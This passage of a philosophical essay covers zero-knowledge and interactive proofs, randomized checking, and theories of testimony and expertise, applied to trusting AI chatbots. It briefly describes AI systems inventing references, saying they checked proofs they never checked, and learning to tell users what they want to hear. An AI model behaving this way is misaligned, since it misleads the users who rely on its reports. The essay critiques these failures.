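| Second | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 3–4 |
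| Shuffled copy | 1–3, 3–2, 2–4, 4–1 |

The first graph is a ring of four points, and the second is a triangle with an extra point attached. Each round of the protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the shuffled copy to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the copy came from.
4. She accepts the round if the answer matches her coin.

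The shuffled copy in the table is a ring, so it came from the first graph. Anyone can see this with four points, but with thousands the verifier may not be able to tell the graphs apart herself. When Goldreich and his co-authors published the protocol, no known kind of written proof that two graphs differ was always short enough for her to check.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover answers every round correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover has no information about the coin and is right half the time, whatever its strategy. As with Freivalds' vectors, each further round halves its chance of passing.

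The verifier's coins have to stay private, because a prover that saw them could pass every round even when the graphs are isomorphic. In the sum-check protocol, however, the verifier can announce each random number as soon as she draws it, since the prover has already committed to its polynomial. László Babai studied proofs with public coins, in which the verifier sends only random strings before making her final decision. Goldreich and colleagues report a theorem by Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that every claim provable with private coins is also provable with public ones, with at most two extra messages.

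Over twenty rounds of the graph protocol, the verifier hears back only the results of her own twenty coin tosses, which she already knew. She becomes convinced because the prover could hardly have known them unless the graphs were different.

Her record of the exchange is not evidence for anyone else, because anyone could forge it. A forger can toss a coin, shuffle the chosen graph, write down the copy and record the toss as the prover's answer. Repeating this twenty times produces a perfect record without any prover, and the method also works when the graphs are isomorphic. A record of a wrong answer is equally easy to forge, so she can't prove to others that a prover failed either. With Miller–Rabin, she could prove it by publishing the base that showed the number was composite.

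### Zero knowledge

An interactive proof is *zero-knowledge* if, when the claim is true, the verifier could have produced everything she sees in the exchange without the prover's help. More exactly, there must be an efficient program whose output she cannot tell apart from a real exchange. Such a program is called a *simulator*, and the forger of graph records is one.

Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, notes that this reasoning assumes the verifier follows the rules. If she sends a graph she found elsewhere instead of shuffling one of the two, she might learn from the prover's answer which of the two that graph matches. The full definition therefore requires a simulator for every efficient strategy the verifier might use, and a more complicated version of the protocol satisfies this definition.

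The same idea applies to more practical claims. Suppose a prover claims that a conference fits into three time slots, with sessions that share a speaker always in different slots, but doesn't want to reveal the schedule. In a protocol that Vadhan describes in terms of colouring a graph with three colours, the prover renames the slots at random, puts each session's slot in a locked box and hands over the boxes. The organizer picks one pair of sessions that share a speaker, receives those two keys and checks that the slots differ. If no such schedule exists, at least one of these pairs must be in the same slot. With 100 pairs, she has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it in each round, and she can repeat the round until the error bound is low enough. Because the prover renames the slots before every round, the organizer sees only two different slots chosen at random each time. She becomes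 almost certain that a schedule exists without learning anything that would help her construct one. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes, so the guarantee depends on unproved but widely accepted assumptions.

Vadhan observes that anyone who reads an ordinary proof can then convince others by copying it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader without giving them that ability. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applied this to mathematics, where someone could persuade a colleague that she has a proof of a theorem without giving him any part of it to publish as his own.

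Philosophers may find the name "zero-knowledge" odd, because the verifier does learn that the claim is true. Bledin (2007), in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, explains the term with a cat who wants to convince a mouse that a path connects the two gates of his maze, without showing him the path. The cat puts the mouse down at a random spot, the mouse names a gate at random, and the cat leads him to it. If no path connects the gates, the cat can do this at most half the time. After repeated rounds, the mouse remembers a collection of walks. He could have collected similar walks by himself, by entering at a random gate, wandering about and turning back, but those would not have convinced him. The walks are still information, and might even happen to join up into a path, so Bledin claims only that, apart from the fact that a path exists, the mouse learns nothing he couldn't have found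 out alone.

In the published version, *Challenging epistemology* (2008), Bledin denies that such protocols are mathematical proofs. He also considers whether philosophers might learn from them that mathematical knowledge can depend on interaction, that it can rest on probabilistic evidence, or that a proof is simply whatever persuades. He thinks each of these lessons is either old or misleading, and he doubts that theoretical computer science needs its own epistemology.

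The first two do seem old. If someone claims to be able to tell two brands of cola apart, a friend can pour twenty glasses out of sight and ask which is which. Twenty right answers will convince the friend, but a written list of them won't convince anyone who doubts that the friend poured fairly. The graph protocol shows why the third is misleading. If a proof were whatever persuades, the same record would be a proof for the verifier but not for her neighbour, because the verifier knows more about how it was written. Logicians can represent that difference with fairly familiar tools. In *A logic of interactive proofs*, Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021) take an existing kind of logic, used to represent people's justifications as well as their beliefs, and extend it to two agents who carry out an interactive proof.

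### Letting other people check

The most direct remedy is for each doubter to rerun the check with her own random choices. To check that a number is prime or that a matrix product is correct, she needs only the claim and a computer. To check an interactive proof, she also needs the prover's cooperation, and each doubter needs a separate exchange with the prover.

One public random draw can replace a thousand private ones. A lottery drawn after the prover publishes its answer is a better source than the digits of π, which the prover knows in advance. Suppose a prover publishes the product of two 1,000×1,000 matrices on Monday, with all arithmetic modulo a prime above 14 million, and everyone agrees to test it with Saturday's lottery numbers. A draw of six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. Readers convert the result into a number x and use 1, x, x² and so on up to x⁹⁹⁹ as the test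 vector. If the product is wrong, some row of errors becomes a nonzero polynomial in x of degree at most 999, which is zero for at most 999 values of x. A wrong product therefore has at most about a one in 14,000 chance of passing, and anyone can repeat the test years later.

This works only if the prover can neither predict nor influence the draw. Readers also have to know about everything the prover submitted, because if it published 14,000 wrong products, one might well pass. An interactive proof needs a new draw for each round, made after the prover's latest reply. With a weekly lottery, a sum-check with 50 variables would take almost a year.

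To avoid the wait, the prover can calculate the questions from its own messages. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string of digits that looks random and changes completely if the text changes at all. The prover applies it to the claim and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the verifier's next question. The finished exchange is a document that any reader can check without contacting the prover. However, this method adds assumptions about the hash function and the prover's computing power, and these can fail. The method also requires a protocol with public coins. It would not work for the graph protocol, because the prover would be calculating the coin tosses it is supposed to guess.

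### When a company checks its own model

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model has solved a hard problem and that the answer passed a randomized check with an error bound of one in a billion. The company was both prover and verifier. The bound is a probability over random draws that only its staff saw, and it holds only if they fixed the answer first, drew fairly and reported every run. Outsiders have to trust that they did. These conditions can fail without anyone lying. Someone may have restarted a failed run because of what looked like a technical fault, or the press office may have picked the one answer that passed out of a great many.

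Publishing the full record of an interactive check might not help, since the company could have written a record like the one for the graphs without running its model. To convince outsiders, the company would have to let them question the model themselves, or take the questions from a public draw or a hash function. It could do any of this without revealing how the model works. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) discuss how to verify properties of a model by querying it, without access to its internals, and how to apply zero-knowledge proofs to a model's computations. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret, though the answer may still be wrong.

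The company's position is much easier if outsiders can test the answer without the model, as they can with a matrix product. It can publish the matrices, and its own tests then hardly matter. If the product is wrong, a single critic with a laptop would probably need only a few tries to find a vector that exposes the error. She could publish the vector, and everyone else could confirm the failure without trusting her or the company.

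## Trust in experts and trust in a checking procedure

Most people will never test a matrix product or a prime number themselves. They will believe someone who knows the subject, as they do about most things. Hardwig (1985) defends this habit in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believes that relativity physics is correct, although he has done none of the research, may lack the mathematical ability to do it, and cannot read the articles that support it. He argues that such a belief is rational as long as he has good reasons to think that experts have good reasons for it. If it were not, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because no one person can keep up with the evidence.

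Hardwig holds that it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. A patient who gets conflicting medical opinions should not read up on his illness and make his own diagnosis, because even a mediocre doctor's opinion will be better than his own. He can ask other doctors whom to believe, but then he depends on them too.

According to Hardwig, a layman has no evidence for an expert's claim, only evidence that the expert knows what she is talking about. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* objects that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. This seems right if evidence is anything that makes a claim more probable. But Hardwig's distinction still helps explain how an expert's word differs from a randomized check. On his view, if a second expert denies the claim, the layman's reasons for believing the first do not count against the second expert's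 evidence. A passed check does count against it, because the check is direct evidence for the claim, even if the verifier has none of the first expert's reasons.

### Whether a hearer needs reasons

Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer has to know about a speaker before believing her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, *reductionists* such as Elizabeth Fricker require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Fricker exempts young children, who haven't lived long enough to have such reasons. Reductionists argue that without this requirement, people could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger they had heard nothing against.

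*Non-reductionists* such as C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge think that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody has time to confirm enough testimony about subjects such as history and medicine to show that testimony is generally reliable. Requiring reasons to trust each speaker also seems too strict, since a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer. Burge applies this default entitlement to any intelligible statement that purports to be true, and says it does not rest on experience of how reliable people are.

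Under Jennifer Lackey's alternative, the speaker must in fact be reliable, and the hearer must have some reasons, though only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. In one of her examples, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. He has no reason to doubt the report, but he has no reason to believe it either, since for all he knows the notebook is a novel.

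Burge's principle entitles a hearer to believe what is intelligible and presented as true, as a chatbot's answer is, but only if she has no grounds for doubt. Anyone who knows that chatbots make up references has such grounds. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver resting in his parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. On all of these views, a user who knows how chatbots can fail needs evidence about the one she is using.

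### Whether an AI system can give testimony

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Fricker and Burge, among others, hold that a chain of testimony gives knowledge only if the first speaker knows the claim by some means other than testimony. If a language model knows nothing, then on this view nobody can gain knowledge from its word alone. Lackey disagrees, citing cases like a creationist teacher who reliably teaches evolution without believing it. The pupils seem to gain knowledge from the teacher, so Lackey requires only that a speaker's statements be reliable, and a machine could meet that condition.

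Testimony also involves responsibility. *AI assertion* argues that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the people it deals with can sanction it. Language models without fine-tuning fail the first requirement. The second is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a user who complains about a false answer may damage the company's reputation without clearly affecting the system. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) denies that language models count as testifiers, because they don't take responsibility for claims as speakers do. They only inherit the products of human testimony, which carry no support unless people's corrections survived training. The paper predicts that general patterns will survive better than details such as who said something and what would count against it. For example, a model might reproduce the style of a legal opinion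 without retaining which court issued it.

By contrast, *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat factual answers from AI systems as testimony. When a system states that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, people check the claim or trust it more or less depending on the subject, as they would with a human speaker. The paper argues that it is inconsistent to dismiss outright the same systems' statements about their inner states.

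*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a reason to treat those statements differently. Šekrst traced models' standard denials of consciousness to the example dialogues that developers used late in training. The denials were common in those dialogues but almost absent from the far larger body of text that the models had learned from first. She argues that a self-report is evidence only if, roughly, it is about the state it seems to report and that state helps produce it. Similarly, a chatbot may say that it has checked every step of a proof because people often write this after a proof, whether or not it did any checking.

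Others try to work out how to judge AI systems without deciding what they are. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, proposes assessing language models by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers where that is useful. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* accepts the term "AI testimony" and sees no need for Ori Freiman's intermediate category of "quasi-testimony". *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* borrows Edward Craig's condition that a good informant must have some detectable mark by which others can judge whether to rely on her. Users need such a mark whether or not they call an AI's answer testimony.

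### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can find such marks when two experts disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many others agree with each of them. Suppose a shopkeeper asks two chatbots whether a contract clause makes her liable for unlimited damages, and one says yes and the other no.

She could compare their *arguments*. She probably can't tell whether the cases they cite support their conclusions, but Goldman thinks she may learn something from the exchange. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He trusts quick and smooth replies less as a sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Chatbots reply this way on any topic. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School,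 recommend cross-examining AI systems as people cross-examine each other, for example by changing an assumption or pointing out a contradiction. But they warn that a capable system may pass all such checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter.

Feeling convinced is also weak evidence when the speaker is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and spent about eight hours each on research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a policy,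 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the volume of text they produced. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Policy questions often have no agreed right answer, so these experiments do not show how often AI systems talk people into false beliefs. But if people's conviction depends this heavily on the amount of text they receive, their conviction is a poor guide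 to whether the text is right.

The shopkeeper could also ask more chatbots and go with the majority. Goldman shows when the *agreement* of other experts is worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the thousandth follower adds nothing to his word. In general, a second expert Y adds support to what a first expert X asserts only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false).

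Suppose two chatbots each flag 90 per cent of the clauses that create unlimited liability and 10 per cent of those that don't. A flag from one chatbot multiplies the odds that a clause creates unlimited liability by nine. If the chatbots' mistakes are independent, a flag from the second multiplies the odds by nine again. But if the second also flags 95 per cent of the clauses the first flags correctly and 90 per cent of those it flags mistakenly, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

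Similar models can make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same web text, and sometimes on each other's outputs. An error on a popular legal website may therefore reach all of them. Goldman notes that experts who never influence each other directly are often influenced by the same third person. A reader can't detect such shared influences from the answers alone, and even Claude Sonnet's eight samples sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

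*Credentials* are another form of agreement, according to Goldman, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners accept. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and results in professional exams. A lawyer who passes the bar exam has usually also learned many things that the exam doesn't cover, which is partly why clients can rely on the credential. A language model may pass without having learned those other things, and it may have seen the questions in training.

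A novice can often find out about an expert's *interests*. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The shopkeeper knows that both chatbot companies profit when customers keep using their products, so this interest doesn't help her choose between their answers. A bias can also arise unintentionally. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, a system may learn to tell people what they want to hear, which in Brooks's case was that his theory worked.

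Goldman thinks *track records* may be the best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check an old answer that was beyond her when the expert gave it. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A court ruling might show the shopkeeper which chatbot was right about an earlier contract. But she could only judge the chatbots on questions that somebody eventually settled in a way she could follow, and those may be easier than the rest. The company may also have replaced the model since then without changing the product's name.

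### Fields where only experts recognize experts

In some fields a novice can't compile an expert's track record. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if ordinary people can tell success from failure, as they can when a mechanic repairs a car, and *subtle* if they cannot. He gives number theory as a likely example of a subtle field, since he can't tell a good proof from machine-made nonsense. Novices can sometimes judge a subtle field through an obvious one that depends on it. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

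A subtle field without such a link is a *cognitive island*. Nguyen suspects that morality and aesthetics are cognitive islands. On an island, people have to use their own judgement to choose advisers, so those with bad judgement tend to choose bad advisers, who make their judgement worse. He calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious. Brooks was in a similar position when he asked his friends for a second opinion.

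A randomized check makes a small part of a subtle field obvious. Someone who knows no number theory can run a Miller–Rabin program on a 300-digit number and read the result. She also has a link of the kind Nguyen describes, because encryption software uses such tests to find primes, and a key mistakenly made from a composite number would usually fail to decrypt messages correctly. However, most of number theory remains subtle, including the proof that Price received, and on islands such as morality, nobody has specified what a check should test.

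### What a randomized check leaves to trust

Goldman's five kinds of evidence all concern the expert, while a randomized check tests the answer itself. If the verifier runs the check properly, the error bound holds even if the prover is lying, guessing or ignorant. Eloquence doesn't help the prover either. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, only passed checks count towards acceptance, so a reply that merely clarifies something adds no evidence.

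The prover's honesty and competence still matter for other reasons. They affect the verifier's prior, so if she learns that the prover usually lies, she needs more rounds to reach the same confidence. She also relies on the prover for completeness, because she can't verify even a true claim if the prover can't or won't answer her questions. And an error bound doesn't protect her from selective truth. A shop's chatbot could prove ten true statements in favour of a product and omit a true statement against it.

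Apart from the prover, she has to trust the following:

| What she relies on | How it can fail | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem behind the error bound | Its proof contains a mistake, or it assumes something untrue of her case | Follow the proof, or ask people who have |
| The program and machine that run the check | A bug passes wrong answers | Try known wrong answers, or run a second program |
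| The random draws | The prover can predict or influence them | Draw after the prover has fixed its answer, from a source it cannot see |
| The specification and reference data | The answer meets the specification but not her need, or the data are wrong | Compare the specification with what she wants, and the data with their source |

Extra rounds cannot lower the risk of error that comes from faults in these. But most of them are easier to trust than the prover, because they stay the same from one question to the next and many people with no stake in the answer can examine them. Mathematicians have been able to look for mistakes in Rabin's theorem since 1980, for example. The specification is the exception, because it may be new each time and only the person asking knows what she wanted.

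This advantage disappears if the prover supplies any of these things. Someone who can't program might ask a chatbot to write the test for its own matrix product. If the program reuses the same vector, or simply prints "passed", the error bound no longer applies, and she has to trust the chatbot again. A second chatbot may make the same mistake in writing the test. She would do better to use a program that other people published before she asked her question.

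### Whether the verifier has to understand the theorem

The person who runs a check may not know why it works. She could learn why Freivalds' test works in a few minutes, but few people could follow the proof of the PCP theorem. If she accepts that theorem because mathematicians do, her confidence in the answer depends partly on their testimony, and Hardwig's account applies to the theorem instead of the answer.

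She is still better off than if she had taken an expert's word for the answer. The mathematicians proved the theorem before the prover gave its answer and had no stake in that answer, and the same theorem covers millions of others. Hardwig says a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, and hers ends with people who have read the proof. If she consulted experts about each answer, she would need a new chain every time, and for some answers no expert would have the evidence.

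She needs the theorem for a bound that covers every wrong answer, because testing the program herself would support only a weaker conclusion. If she gave it 1,000 wrong products and it rejected them all, she would have evidence of her own, of the kind reductionists ask for. But she could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the program passes fewer than about three in 1,000 wrong products of the sort she tried, a much weaker bound than one in a million. She would also learn very little about a wrong answer that a prover has designed to pass.

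A sceptic could object that if she has to justify relying on the theorem before she can learn from the check, perhaps she also has to justify relying on the mathematicians, then her reasons for doing that, and so on forever. But even a mathematician who has followed the proof himself couldn't meet this demand, because he relies on his memory and on rules of inference, and he can't justify either without using them. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady considers testimony largely on a par with memory and deduction as a source of knowledge. If he is right, she can stop at the mathematicians' word as reasonably as someone who has followed the proof can stop at his own memory. It would still be sensible for her to look for signs that the mathematicians disagree.

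### Reliable processes and opaque machines

*Reliabilism*, which Goldman did much to develop, avoids the regress in another way. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that it does. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called it *computational reliabilism*. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but they argue that scientists can be justified in believing its results if the process is reliable. Scientists can judge its reliability from tests of the program and its fit with the world, results that stay the same when the model varies, a history of successful use, and expert judgement.

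For a language model, these grounds have the same weaknesses as Goldman's criteria. They suit a checking program much better, because such a program is short and does only one thing. But a low error bound does not by itself make a process reliable in the reliabilist's sense. If nearly all of a prover's answers are wrong, most of those that pass a check with a few random vectors may be wrong too. A reliabilist therefore has to count the prover's answers as part of the process, although after enough rounds of checking, the quality of those answers makes very little difference.

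Burge, by contrast, extended his default entitlement to computer proofs in 1998, including that of the four-colour theorem. He argued that people can be entitled to treat a computer as a resource for reason without first collecting evidence that it is reliable. On his view, mathematical knowledge from a computer can even be a priori, because the justification does not depend on experience.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge that people can get a priori knowledge from programs that automate human forms of mathematical reasoning. They don't think his argument extends to neural networks, which are too opaque for anyone to tell whether they reason this way. But they think people can still get a priori knowledge from an opaque machine if they attach a proof checker that automates human proof-checking. On this view, nobody needs to understand the machine, and the proof may be too long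 for a person to survey.

A randomized check also combines an opaque prover with a verifier that people understand, but it's less clear that it could give a priori knowledge. A person could carry out every step of Freivalds' test by hand, so the test automates a human way of checking, but it also relies on a physical source of random numbers. A defender of Burge could reply that a proof checker also needs a working chip, and that the chip and the random source are both only background conditions. This reply seems weaker for the randomized test, because randomness is a premise of the argument for its error bound. Someone who only wants to avoid wrong answers doesn't need to settle this, since the risk is the same either way.

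### Trust, reliance and checking

People rely on clocks and bridges, but many philosophers doubt that people can trust them. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Katherine Hawley instead explains trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

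On either account, the verifier can rely on a Miller–Rabin program but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments. She can trust the people who wrote it. Whether an AI system can have goodwill or make commitments is disputed, but the company that runs it can make commitments about its products.

In separate work, C. Thi Nguyen defends a broader account of trust, in which trusting something means taking an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she stops thinking about whether it will hold. Someone who uses the same checking program every day may well come to trust it in the same way, and may then stop looking for bugs.

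On this last account, checking an answer moves a person's trust from the prover to the procedure. To check an answer is to question it, so it seems obvious that checking excludes trust, but she can't question everything at once. While she tests the answer, she takes the program and the theorem for granted.

On the other two accounts, trust requires reliance, and checking rules out trust only where it removes the need to rely. Suppose a company audits one expense claim in twenty, chosen at random. It still relies on its employees' honesty for the other nineteen, and it can trust them while auditing them. If it verified every receipt with the shop, it would no longer rely on them for accurate claims, though it could still trust them in other matters.

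The same distinction applies to an AI system. A user who runs a strong check on every answer does not need to trust the system to be right. If checking every answer is impractical, she might test only one in twenty, picked at random after the system has given them all. If 60 tested answers all pass, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the system's answers to such questions are wrong. This gives her some reason to rely on the untested answers, though the figure is an average and gives no error bound for any particular one. She would have much less reason if the system could predict which answers she would test, because even a dishonest system would benefit from getting those right.

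## What understanding provides that an error bound does not

A user may have answers that have all passed a strong check and still not know why any of them is right. What she lacks depends on what understanding is and what people use it for.

### What it takes to understand why

The first ten odd numbers, from 1 to 19, add up to 100. Anyone can confirm this on a calculator without learning why the total is a perfect square. Building a square out of tiles shows why. Three tiles placed along two sides of a single tile make a 2×2 square, five more make a 3×3 square, and so on. Each odd number after 1 is the number of tiles in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next, so the first ten make a 10×10 square.

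The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), defines understanding by six abilities. Someone who understands why the sum is 100 can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can work out the sum from the fact about borders, and can name the borders as the reason when she is given the sum. She can also do both in similar cases, such as inferring that the first eleven odd numbers add up to 121. If she is told that 1 + 7 + 19 = 27, she may see that 7 and 19 are the shells that turn one cube into the next.

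On this account, a person can know why something is true without understanding why. If a reliable teacher tells a pupil "because of the borders", the pupil may know the reason and still be unable to use it.

Jonathan Kvanvig also denies that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but his argument is about luck. In a 2003 book he imagines someone who has read about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. She can answer any question on the subject correctly, but most books about it are wrong and she happened to pick up an accurate one. On many accounts of knowledge, this luck prevents her from knowing what she read. Kvanvig holds that she still understands it, because she has the right information and sees how it fits together. Stephen Grimm replied in 2006 that such luck threatens understanding as much as it threatens knowledge.

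Kvanvig allows someone who understands a subject to be wrong about minor details, such as the date of a small battle, but requires the central parts of what she believes to be true. Catherine Elgin thinks this is still too strict. A central part of Copernicus's theory, that the planets move in circles, was false, yet he understood their motions better than people who put the Earth in the middle. Physicists explain the behaviour of real gases with an "ideal" gas whose molecules take up no space, and no such gas exists. A defender of Kvanvig can reply that physicists believe only that real gases behave roughly as if they were ideal, which is true. This reply works less well for Copernicus, because he did believe that the planets move in circles.

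Whichever side is right in these disagreements, someone who knows only that an answer passed doesn't understand why it is true. Suppose the organizer's chatbot claims that no schedule can meet all her requirements, and the claim passes a sum-check with a tiny error bound. She might be able to follow an explanation if given one, but she has none of the other abilities in Hills's account. She can't say what makes a schedule impossible, or whether one more room would help. For Kvanvig and Elgin, understanding involves seeing the connections among many pieces of information, and she has only one. Even if she knows that no such schedule exists, and Hamami would deny that she does, she doesn't understand why.

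She may well understand why she should *believe* the claim if she can follow how sum-check catches false ones. But that explanation doesn't involve rooms or speakers, and it would be the same for any other claim that passed the check.

### What people use understanding for

Understanding would matter little if an error bound did the same jobs. The table compares them.

| What understanding helps people do | Does a randomized check do it? | Example |
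|---|---|---|
| Be sure that the answer is right | Yes, for the exact claim tested | A wrong matrix product passes twenty random vectors less than once in a million |
| Repair errors | In part | A failed test of a matrix shows which rows to recalculate, but a failed sum-check doesn't give the right total |
| Extend the answer to new cases | No | Checking the sum of the first ten odd numbers leaves the sum of the first eleven open |
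| Notice that the question was badly put | No | A schedule passes although the organizer forgot to allow for travel time |
| Explain the answer to those affected | No | A speaker who can't have a Monday slot learns only that the refusal was correct |
| Decide what to investigate next | In part | A number that fails the Miller–Rabin test must have factors to look for |

A randomized check often gives better assurance than understanding does, because when someone has followed a 50-page proof, the chance that they missed a mistake has not been measured.

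How much a failed check helps with repairs depends on the test. When a random vector exposes a wrong matrix product, the two sides disagree in particular rows, and each of those rows contains an error. After twenty vectors, the chance that a given faulty row has gone undetected is less than one in a million. In a 1,000×1,000 matrix with one bad row, the verifier can recalculate that row with a million multiplications instead of redoing all billion. This works because each row of the product is computed separately. In an argument, however, one wrong step may affect everything after it, and deciding whether the conclusion survives requires someone who understands what the step was for.

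Suppose the chatbot also names three of the organizer's 2,000 requirements that can't all hold: Lee gives the keynote on Monday, the keynote is in the large hall, and the large hall is closed on Monday. She can see the contradiction herself, without any randomized check. She can also explain it to Lee and predict that moving the keynote to Tuesday will remove this conflict, though others may remain. This modest understanding comes from the content of the explanation. A sum-check supplies no such content, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to withhold it. But a short explanation doesn't always exist, because some contradictions depend on thousands of requirements at once.

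She may also learn from the three requirements that she asked the wrong question. If the hall is open on Monday and a clerk mistyped the date, the chatbot's claim was true of her list but didn't help her, and she couldn't have learned this from a passed check. Mathematicians find bad definitions in a similar way, when they notice that a proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions. Either the theorem is more general than anyone thought, or the statement doesn't mean what its author intended.

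A verified answer gives later research some guidance, because people can stop looking for its opposite, but it leaves out other useful information. Schliesser, discussing Tao, describes this as a trade-off between truth and informativeness. Mathematicians who reach an answer slowly, through dead ends, also learn which tools work and how different parts of the subject are connected. They don't learn this from an AI system that goes straight to the answer. Schliesser expects this to make checking harder, because people who know less about the related mathematics are worse at judging the next answer. A check with an error bound avoids that problem, but only for questions where such a check exists.

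### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof took more than 1,000 hours of computer time and started the modern debate about proofs that nobody can read.

The plan of the proof is fairly simple. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning that if a map containing it needed five colours, some smaller map would too. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. The computer checked reducibility one arrangement at a time, and no person could work through all its calculations.

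Kempe's 1879 proof followed the same plan with only a few cases, but it contained a mistake in the case where a country has five neighbours. Percy Heawood, who found the mistake in 1890, understood the method well enough to save part of it and use it to prove that *five* colours are always enough. Appel and Haken also built on Kempe's method later. If a test had rejected Kempe's proof with a tiny chance of error, mathematicians would have learned that the proof was wrong, but not which parts of it they could keep.

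Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody has surveyed the reducibility calculations in the proof of the four-color theorem. He concluded that accepting the theorem changes what counts as a proof, because mathematicians now rely partly on something like an experiment.

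Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon, who at first published proofs that the others could follow. Later, when a step was too long for anyone to check, Simon justified it with the words "Simon says", and the others accepted it because he had always been right. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, even if the evidence for the computer's reliability is better. An AI system that produces a theorem with no checkable proof is closer to Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, since other people could read their program and run their own.

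Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people check that something is a proof but is not part of what makes it one. On this view, a computer extends their ability to check, much as pencil and paper did. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and that anyone who accepts them assumes that a person or a machine calculated correctly. Both replies seem right about whether the theorem is established. But they defend the proof as evidence, and a reader can accept both without understanding any better why four colours are enough.

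In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and Georges Gonthier then had a proof assistant check the whole argument, a project he described in 2008. There is now hardly any doubt that the proof is correct, but it still relies on a long list of cases. Mathematicians understand the proof's plan, and the 1990s version also led to a faster method for colouring maps. But they have no explanation for why these particular arrangements should all turn out to be reducible.

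In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians also wanted to understand the proof. He described their job as helping people to understand mathematics, and said that proving theorems was only one way to do this.

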